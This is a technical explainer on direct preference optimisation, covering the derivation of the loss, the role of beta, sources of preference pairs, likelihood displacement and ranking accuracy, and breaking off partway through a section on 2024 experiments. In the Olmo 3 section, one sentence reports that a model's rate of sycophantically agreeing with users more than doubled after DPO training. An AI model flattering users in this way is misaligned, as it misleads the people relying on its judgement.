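# Token probabilities, preference margins and decoding in direct preference optimisation

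## What direct preference optimisation trains a model to do

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO needs neither the scoring model nor reinforcement learning. It makes small changes to the language model's parameters to lower a single number, the loss, which is calculated from the probabilities that language models give to whole responses.

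### Probabilities of tokens and of responses

A language model handles text as tokens (whole words, pieces of words or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

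$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

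$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. Logarithms are needed in practice because the products become tiny. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$ and a log-probability of about −139. The absolute likelihood of a response is this log-probability without comparison to another response or model. Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower absolute likelihoods than short ones, whatever their quality.

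To produce text, software has to pick tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so a token that comes a close second never appears at that step, however often one repeats the prompt.

Sampling divides all the logits by a number called the temperature, $T$, then draws each token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. Greedy decoding is the limit as $T$ approaches 0, so it is also called temperature 0.

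### Supervised finetuning, preference pairs and the reference model

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gives the right name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

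Supervised finetuning (SFT) is usually the first part of that further training. It uses prompts paired with responses worth imitating, and its loss is the negative of the log-probability defined above. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises the absolute likelihood of the target responses, averaged over the data.

Good responses are often easier to recognise than to write. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves a score of 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two answers is safer. A preference pair records such a choice. It consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose", though many papers write "chosen" and "rejected"). The choice may come from a person, another AI model or an automatic check. Selecting the dispreferred response matters as much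 as selecting the preferred one. If every dispreferred response is plainly bad, Zhao notes, the model may learn format or blanket refusal from the pairs and little about subtle errors. If the two responses are nearly alike, the labels become noisy.

DPO normally starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO measures every change in probability against this reference. Developers who work with a public dataset may not have the SFT model that produced its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first finetune a model on the preferred responses alone and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data.

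### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The DPO loss comes out of the RLHF problem by algebra. RLHF supposes that a reward $r(x, y)$, a single score for each response to each prompt, lies behind the labels. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of comparisons, links the two:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

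The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. It is 50 per cent when the two rewards are equal, 73 per cent when the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1, and 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. The formula leaves out rater fatigue, unclear instructions and disagreement about values, all of which affect real labels, but it yields a simple loss.

**The objective.** RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises, on average over prompts,

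$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model, equal to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by beta ($\beta$), a positive number that the developer sets. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$; it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

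**Its optimum.** The objective is an average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now let

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big),$$

so that $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$ sums to one and is a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence from $\pi$ to that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best model is therefore

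$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The second response has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the second response's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40. With $\beta = 10$ it rises to only 0.22, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 0.99.

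**The reward, solved for.** With a real language model this optimum is out of direct reach, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

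**The cancellation.** The troublesome constant depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both members of a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out (at the price of leaving the level of each reward open). It remains to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to choose its parameters so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. With $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability that this model gives to a response $y$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's, the resulting DPO loss is

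$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Each of the two terms that begin with $\beta$ is an implicit reward. Because a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, this reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, and the loss for a given pair depends only on this margin.

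Computing the loss for a pair takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two models. For example, the reference model might give the preferred response −100 and the dispreferred one −98, while the trained model gives them −97 and −103. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.5, the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities for each pair once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

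The preference label applies to the whole response, but the loss is computed from the probabilities of its individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the same loss with each implicit reward as a sum of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the response's tokens. One judgement about a 300-token answer therefore affects 300 predictions, including those for tokens that had nothing to do with the rater's choice.

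### What beta controls

In the derivation, beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the finished loss, it multiplies the log-ratios. These roles are consistent because a larger beta reduces the change needed to reach a given margin. To reach a margin of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$, training has to raise the preferred response's log-probability by 10 relative to the dispreferred one's, compared with the reference model. With $\beta = 5$, a relative increase of 0.2 is enough. Since the loss flattens as the margin grows, training with a smaller beta keeps widening the gap between the two log-probabilities for longer. Lambert calls beta a crucial setting whose best value depends on the model and the data.

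Published values of beta differ widely. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 0.1, while *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used 5 for a DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model. These values may not be directly comparable, because the effect of beta depends on which version of the loss it multiplies. The DPO loss as derived here sums log-probabilities over tokens, but a common variant, length-normalised DPO, averages them, which makes the log-ratio for a response of several hundred tokens several hundred times smaller. The difference in beta alone is therefore not evidence that the second run stayed fifty times closer to its reference model.

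### Who writes the responses

The loss does not require the model in training to have written either response. In the original outline, Rafailov and colleagues sample two responses per prompt from the reference model and have people choose between them. Such pairs are called on-policy because they come from the model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the "policy". Off-policy pairs are written by others, nowadays mostly other language models.

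The term "on-policy" is used more loosely in preference tuning than in reinforcement learning, where on-policy data must come from the current model. Lambert explains that in preference tuning it also covers responses from the checkpoint at which tuning began. Pairs of these responses become outdated as the model changes during training, because the dataset stays fixed. Online DPO, a variant, avoids this by sampling new responses from the current model throughout training.

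*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* builds pairs from samples in a typical way. It draws five responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, scores them, and pairs the best with the worst if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. These thresholds discard prompts on which all five samples are about equally good.

Developers disagree about how much it matters where the responses come from. Work from late 2024, especially the Tülu 3 recipe, indicated that some should come from the model being trained, so that the loss acts on the kind of text it generates. Delta learning, a later approach, emphasises the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair and treats their source as secondary. Lambert describes best practice as still evolving. The source does affect the starting point of training, because a response in another model's style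 may have a very low absolute likelihood under the model being trained from the first step.

### A current recipe with a DPO stage

The best-documented recent example is Olmo 3, a family of open models. Its developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pretraining: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores responses largely by automatic checks such as running code against tests. For the Instruct models, which answer without a long preliminary chain of reasoning, SFT used about 2.15 million prompts and DPO about 260,000. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another open model, also describes a DPO-style preference stage after SFT.

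The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct come mainly from two sources of roughly equal size. In the first, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B the dispreferred one. The developers assumed that the larger model's response was better and used no judge. In the second, a GPT model judged responses from a pool of models. The developers' first attempts at this second half brought no gain, and they suspected that the responses in the pool were all too good to offer a contrast. They then made sure that the pool always included weak models and used the worst response as the dispreferred one.

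The DPO stage raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 65.1 to 79.6, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 21.8 to 43.3. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 20.0 to 18.8. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled at the DPO stage, and that the pairs built from the large and the small Qwen model raised this rate more than the judged pairs did.

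Ettinger and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning models of the same family. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, which trains the model to make those responses more likely, made their model worse. The model improved when they used DPO to train it to prefer the same kind of responses over much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

This casts some doubt on a natural reading of DPO, in which it teaches a model to produce the preferred responses. SFT raises the absolute likelihood of its targets because its loss depends only on that likelihood. In the DPO loss, the likelihood of the preferred response appears only as part of a difference with that of the rejected response. Benchmark scores grade newly generated text, so they don't show whether training makes the preferred response more likely in absolute terms or only relative to the rejected one.

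## The margin a preference loss sets and the likelihood it leaves open

During DPO, a preferred response can become more likely relative to the dispreferred one and still become less likely than it was before training. Four quantities describe such cases, and all of them can be computed from the log-probabilities in the DPO loss. The table gives their values for the example pair above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and reference log-probabilities of −100 (preferred) and −98 (dispreferred).

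| Quantity | Formula | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute likelihood | $\ell_\theta(y)$ | −97 (preferred), −103 (dispreferred) |
| Implicit reward | $\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ | 0.3 (preferred), −0.5 (dispreferred) |
| Log-probability gap | $\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$ | 6 |
| Reward margin | implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$ | 0.8 |

The margin and the gap are easy to confuse, since both compare the two responses. Rearranging the formula for the margin shows how they are related:

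$$\text{margin} = \beta\,\big(\text{gap}_\theta - \text{gap}_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reference model's gap was −2 and the trained model's is 6, so the margin is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. A positive margin means only that the gap has grown. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that even when the margin is positive, the preferred response can be less probable than the rejected one, and both may have lost probability.

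The implicit reward, by contrast, tracks absolute likelihood, so a negative value for the preferred responses in a training log means their likelihood has fallen.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports such a run. It trained GPT-2 Medium, a small, old language model, on 100 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, the average gap rose from 11.7 to 128.6, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the dispreferred responses from −258.9 to −436.9. A drop of 61 in log-probability divides a response's probability by more than $10^{26}$. Developers normally make far fewer than a thousand passes over the data, so a drop this large is not typical, but the preferred responses' average log-probability had already fallen by 33 by epoch 100.

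### A shift that the loss cannot register

Suppose that training changes the log-probabilities of both responses by the same constant $c$. The margin becomes

$$\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) + c - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_l) + c - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big],$$

and $c$ cancels. In the example, subtracting 20 from both of the trained model's log-probabilities gives −117 and −123. The implicit rewards drop to −1.7 and −2.5, but the margin is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37, even though each response is now about 485 million times less likely. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination.

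The same property affects how hard each pair pulls on the model during training. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. A pair with a wide margin therefore has almost no further influence, however unlikely its preferred response has become. Guo and colleagues note that pretraining and SFT leave both responses far more probable than meaningless text. If DPO erodes this advantage through forgetting, the loss gives no incentive to restore it once the margin is wide.

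*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. It considers a version of the loss that allows for a small chance that each label is wrong, which makes the ideal margin finite. Every pair of probabilities with the ideal ratio then minimises the loss. For example, if the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one, $\beta$ is 1 and the label error rate is 1 in 11, the ideal ratio is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 have this ratio and make both responses more likely than before, but 0.001 and 0.00005 also have it and make both less likely. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, which limits how far they can rise together, but they can fall together arbitrarily close to zero.

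The ordinary DPO loss treats every label as certain, so a wider margin always lowers it. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that lowering the dispreferred response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise this loss, even if the preferred response's probability also falls, as long as it does not approach zero too. In the paper's example, the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the dispreferred one. If the dispreferred response stays at 0.1, the preferred one can rise to 0.9 at most, which gives a margin of only 0.08 with $\beta = 0.1$. A margin of 1 requires the dispreferred response to fall to roughly 0.00001. This ceiling matters for short responses that are already probable. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −139 has ample room to rise, but the loss does not require it to.

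### The definition of likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the fall of the preferred response the name likelihood displacement and a formal definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the model's parameters before and after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Displacement occurs if training lowers the loss, $\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{fin}}) < \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{init}})$, and also

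$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w \mid x).$$

For a single pair, the condition is just that the preferred response's log-probability has fallen.

When the loss on a pair falls, the margin between the two responses grows. So if the preferred response has lost log-probability, the dispreferred response must have lost more. The same holds for averages over a dataset when training starts from the reference model, because the loss is a convex function of the margin.

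The meaning of "displacement" varies between papers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a tendency of both probabilities to go to zero. This is a stronger condition than the definition of Razin and colleagues, under which a fall from 0.30 to 0.29 counts.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

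### Three models with the same loss

A small example shows how much these outcomes can differ at the same loss. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, each a single token. The data contain one preference pair, in which A is preferred to B. The other two responses, C (good) and D (bad), do not appear in the data. The table compares the reference model with three possible results of training at $\beta = 0.1$. Its last column gives the chance of sampling a good response (A or C) at temperature 1.

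| | A | B | C | D | Margin | Loss | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 40% |
| Model 1 (A gains) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.230 | 0.585 | 57% |
| Model 2 (C gains) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.230 | 0.585 | 75% |
| Model 3 (D gains) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.230 | 0.585 | 19% |

A is 1.5 times as likely as B in the reference model and 15 times as likely in all three trained models. The log-probability gap has therefore grown by $\log 10$, or 2.303, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the common margin of 0.230. The implicit reward of A is 0.041 in Model 1 and −0.069 in Models 2 and 3, so displacement has occurred in Models 2 and 3. It is benign in Model 2 and catastrophic in Model 3, but no statistic computed from the training pair can distinguish the two models, because A and B have exactly the same probabilities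 in both.

In the best model in the table, the preferred response became half as likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives theoretical grounds for thinking that this can happen in practice. It analyses a model that uses a linear function of a response's features instead of separate parameters for every response, so a comparison between two responses also carries information about a third. If the data cover the features well enough, DPO can make both responses in the data less likely and the best response more likely, even though the data never contained it. In the paper's simulations, the best response gained probability in this way.

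The three models also differ in their divergence from the reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.15 for Model 1, 0.82 for Model 2 and 0.38 for Model 3. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective would therefore be different for each model, but the DPO loss is the same for all three.

This does not contradict the derivation of DPO. Any model is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective when the reward is its own implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This reward is highest for A in Model 1, for C in Model 2 and for D in Model 3. The difference in reward between A and B is the same in all three models, and one preference pair gives information only about that difference.

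If the data also compared A with C and C with D, and training reached a definite margin on each pair, the three margins would fix the ratios among all four probabilities. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the ratios would determine them. Guo and colleagues establish a general version of this. They split the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, into a term that favours preferred responses and a regulariser. If the pairs cover every response, the regulariser is zero only when the trained model equals the reference model. However, real prompts have far too many possible responses for any dataset to cover. When developers compute the regulariser from labelled pairs alone, it depends only on the gaps within those pairs and leaves the overall level of the likelihoods undetermined.

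### Why a fall might be expected

The invariance of the loss explains why a fall is possible, but it permits a rise just as well. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preferred response's likelihood should in fact fall. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

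The average implicit reward over the reference model's responses is the negative of the KL divergence between the reference and trained models, multiplied by β, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's responses instead.

This does not by itself imply that the preferred response becomes less likely. In Model 1, the average implicit reward over all four responses, weighted by their reference probabilities, is −0.024, yet A has an implicit reward of 0.041. Rafailov and colleagues point to the practice of finetuning the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If the reference model then produces responses with the same distribution as the preferred ones, the average above is over preferred responses. At the optimum $\pi^*$ of training, their mean implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\,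 \pi^*)$, which is negative unless training leaves the model unchanged.

They also ran an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for preferred responses stayed above zero.

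**Does the reference model match the preferred responses?** Let $p_w$ be the distribution from which the preferred responses come. Adding and subtracting $\log p_w$ gives an equation that holds for any reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The preferred responses gain likelihood on average if the trained model is closer to their distribution than the reference model was. If the reference model matches that distribution perfectly, the first term on the right is zero and the average can only fall. If the match is poor, the average can rise, which fits the Pythia result without SFT.

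A perfect match is unrealistic because SFT on one preferred response per prompt cannot teach a model the full distribution of good answers. Many developers also do not aim for one. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues recommended SFT on the preferred responses only as a fallback. Nothing guarantees a match when a different model wrote the preferred responses, as Qwen3 32B did for about half of the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs.

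On-policy pairs do not satisfy the premise either. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the two together follow its distribution, but the preferred ones alone do not. The average of the two mean implicit rewards is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. It follows that

$$\text{mean reward of } y_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean margin}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

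The probabilities of the preferred responses can therefore rise on average, as long as the margin grows enough relative to how far the model moves. SFT does not appear to be necessary for these probabilities to fall, since Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models trained without it.

Whether training reaches the optimum matters for the size of the fall and for which responses it affects, but not for its direction. The KL identity holds for every model that differs from the reference model, including one halfway through training, so a perfectly matched reference model implies a fall at any stage.

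With unlimited data, the optimum has a simple form. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that minimising the DPO loss reweights the reference model according to the ratio between the preferred and the dispreferred distributions, even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the two members of each pair are drawn independently, from $p_w$ and $p_l$, this gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

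Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The first makes up 60 per cent of the preferred responses and 40 per cent of the dispreferred ones, and the second makes up the rest. Suppose also that the reference model matches the preferred distribution exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, and the first response's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9998 while the second's falls from 0.4 to 0.0002. The mean log-probability of the preferred responses drops by 2.7, as the KL argument predicts, even though the response that makes up most of them has become more likely. A fall in the mean can therefore come from a severe drop in a minority of preferred responses.

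Real datasets are finite, and with finite data the optimum is no longer unique. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the dispreferred responses' total probability goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. A model can meet these conditions with almost all its probability on the preferred responses or on responses absent from the data. Beta affects how quickly training approaches such a solution, but not which solutions are available.

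A language model shares its parameters across responses, so training can't change each probability separately, and developers usually stop after one or a few passes over the data. The solution a run approaches therefore depends on the model and the training procedure as well as the loss. The KL argument gives a good reason to expect the likelihood of the preferred responses to fall if the reference model was produced by SFT on those responses. For other reference models, it doesn't determine whether that likelihood rises or falls.

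### The missing normalisation

The KL argument also requires a reference model, which some preference losses lack. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the trained model's own length-normalised likelihood as the reward, and its preferred responses can lose likelihood too. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for an explanation that covers both DPO and SimPO, and they attribute the drop in likelihood to the missing normalisation of the implicit reward.

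The term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which contains the normalising sum from the derivation of DPO, cancels out of the loss. According to Im and colleagues, the loss therefore does not reward keeping a good estimate of $Z(x)$, and the pairs contain too few responses to estimate it well.

In one example, a dispreferred response has a likelihood of 0.4, a preferred one 0.3 and an unseen one 0.3. Training lowers the first two likelihoods and leaves the third at 0.3. The total is now less than one, so rescaling the likelihoods to sum to one raises the unseen response's probability above 0.3, although no training example involved it.

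Taken literally, this cannot happen in a language model. The softmax function makes the probabilities add up to one at every step of training, so $Z$ is always 1, as Im and colleagues themselves state. The original DPO paper likewise explains that, among all the rewards that imply the same preferences, DPO's parameterisation selects the one for which this sum equals one. However, the loss has no term for how the model divides its probability between the two responses in the pair and all other responses.

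Read this way, the diagnosis is close to the underdetermination that Guo and colleagues describe, with the emphasis on unseen responses. In the four-response example, the pair's combined probability is 0.50 in the reference model, 0.48 in Model 1 and 0.16 in both Model 2 and Model 3. Im and colleagues propose a regulariser that holds this total steady. It would favour Model 1, but it could not distinguish the benign displacement in Model 2 from the catastrophic one in Model 3.

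The diagnosis also does not explain the direction of the change, because a loss without a term for the pair's total allows the total to rise as readily as to fall. Im and colleagues do add evidence about where in a response the fall occurs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared each token's log-probability before and after. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10. That drop alone makes the response about 22,000 times less likely.

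They suggest that this concentration explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while lowering the likelihood of the preferred ones. Their scores for the Llama model are mixed. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.8 to 21.7 per cent, while the uncorrected rate went from 25.1 to 24.2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Its average over seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by 3.25 points.

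## Whether a wider margin changes which response the model ranks first

Even when the reward margin is positive, the preferred response may still be the less likely of the two, because the reference model may have started far on the wrong side. Solving the formula for the margin for the trained model's gap gives

$$\text{gap}_\theta = \text{gap}_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\text{margin}}{\beta}.$$

The trained model ranks the preferred response first only if the margin divided by $\beta$ exceeds the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the dispreferred response.

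Suppose the reference gap is −8 nats (the nat is the unit of natural logarithms), which makes the dispreferred response about 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one. Training then raises the gap to −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47, but the dispreferred response is still 20 times as likely. The ranking would flip only if the margin rose above 0.8. A margin of exactly 0.8 would make the two responses equally likely, whereas the same margin took the gap from −2 to 6 for the pair with reference log-probabilities of −100 and −98.

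Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs whose log-probability gap is positive, and reward accuracy is the share whose margin is positive. The pair in this example therefore counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more useful in practice because users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model.

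### How low the loss must go

Chen and colleagues turn the flip condition into a threshold on the loss. Let $c$ be the reference model's gap in favour of the dispreferred response, so that $c = -\text{gap}_{\text{ref}}$. The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

This follows from the condition on the margin, because the loss for a pair falls steadily as its margin grows. The table gives the threshold for several reference gaps at $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5.

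| Reference gap (nats) | Margin at the flip | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| −8 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| −20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| −100 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

A pair with a reference gap of −50 has lost almost 99 per cent of its initial weight by the time its ranking flips. The weight depends only on the margin, so a pair that the model still ranks wrongly gets the same weight as a correctly ranked pair with the same margin. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that training can get trapped just short of the flip, because the gradient weakens as the model's gap approaches zero. This fits the lower rows of the table better than the upper ones. With a reference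 gap of −8, the weight at the flip is still more than 60 per cent of its starting value, so ordinary training could plausibly flip the ranking.

Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then the optimum of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\text{gap}^* = \text{gap}_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

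When three in four raters prefer $y_w$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the second term is 11 nats. A reference gap of −8 becomes 3, so the ranking flips, but a gap of −20 only rises to −9, so the ranking stays the same. With $\beta = 1$ the term is only 1.1 nats, and neither ranking flips. The KL penalty, rather than a training failure, keeps such pairs in the reference model's order.

Most datasets record only a single label per pair, so the ideal margin is infinite and every pair would flip if training went on long enough. How many flip in practice depends on when developers stop training.

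### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO to three models that were fairly small for 2024: GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and repeated the process with three random seeds. During training they tracked 1,000 pairs from the training set, grouped by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current model did.

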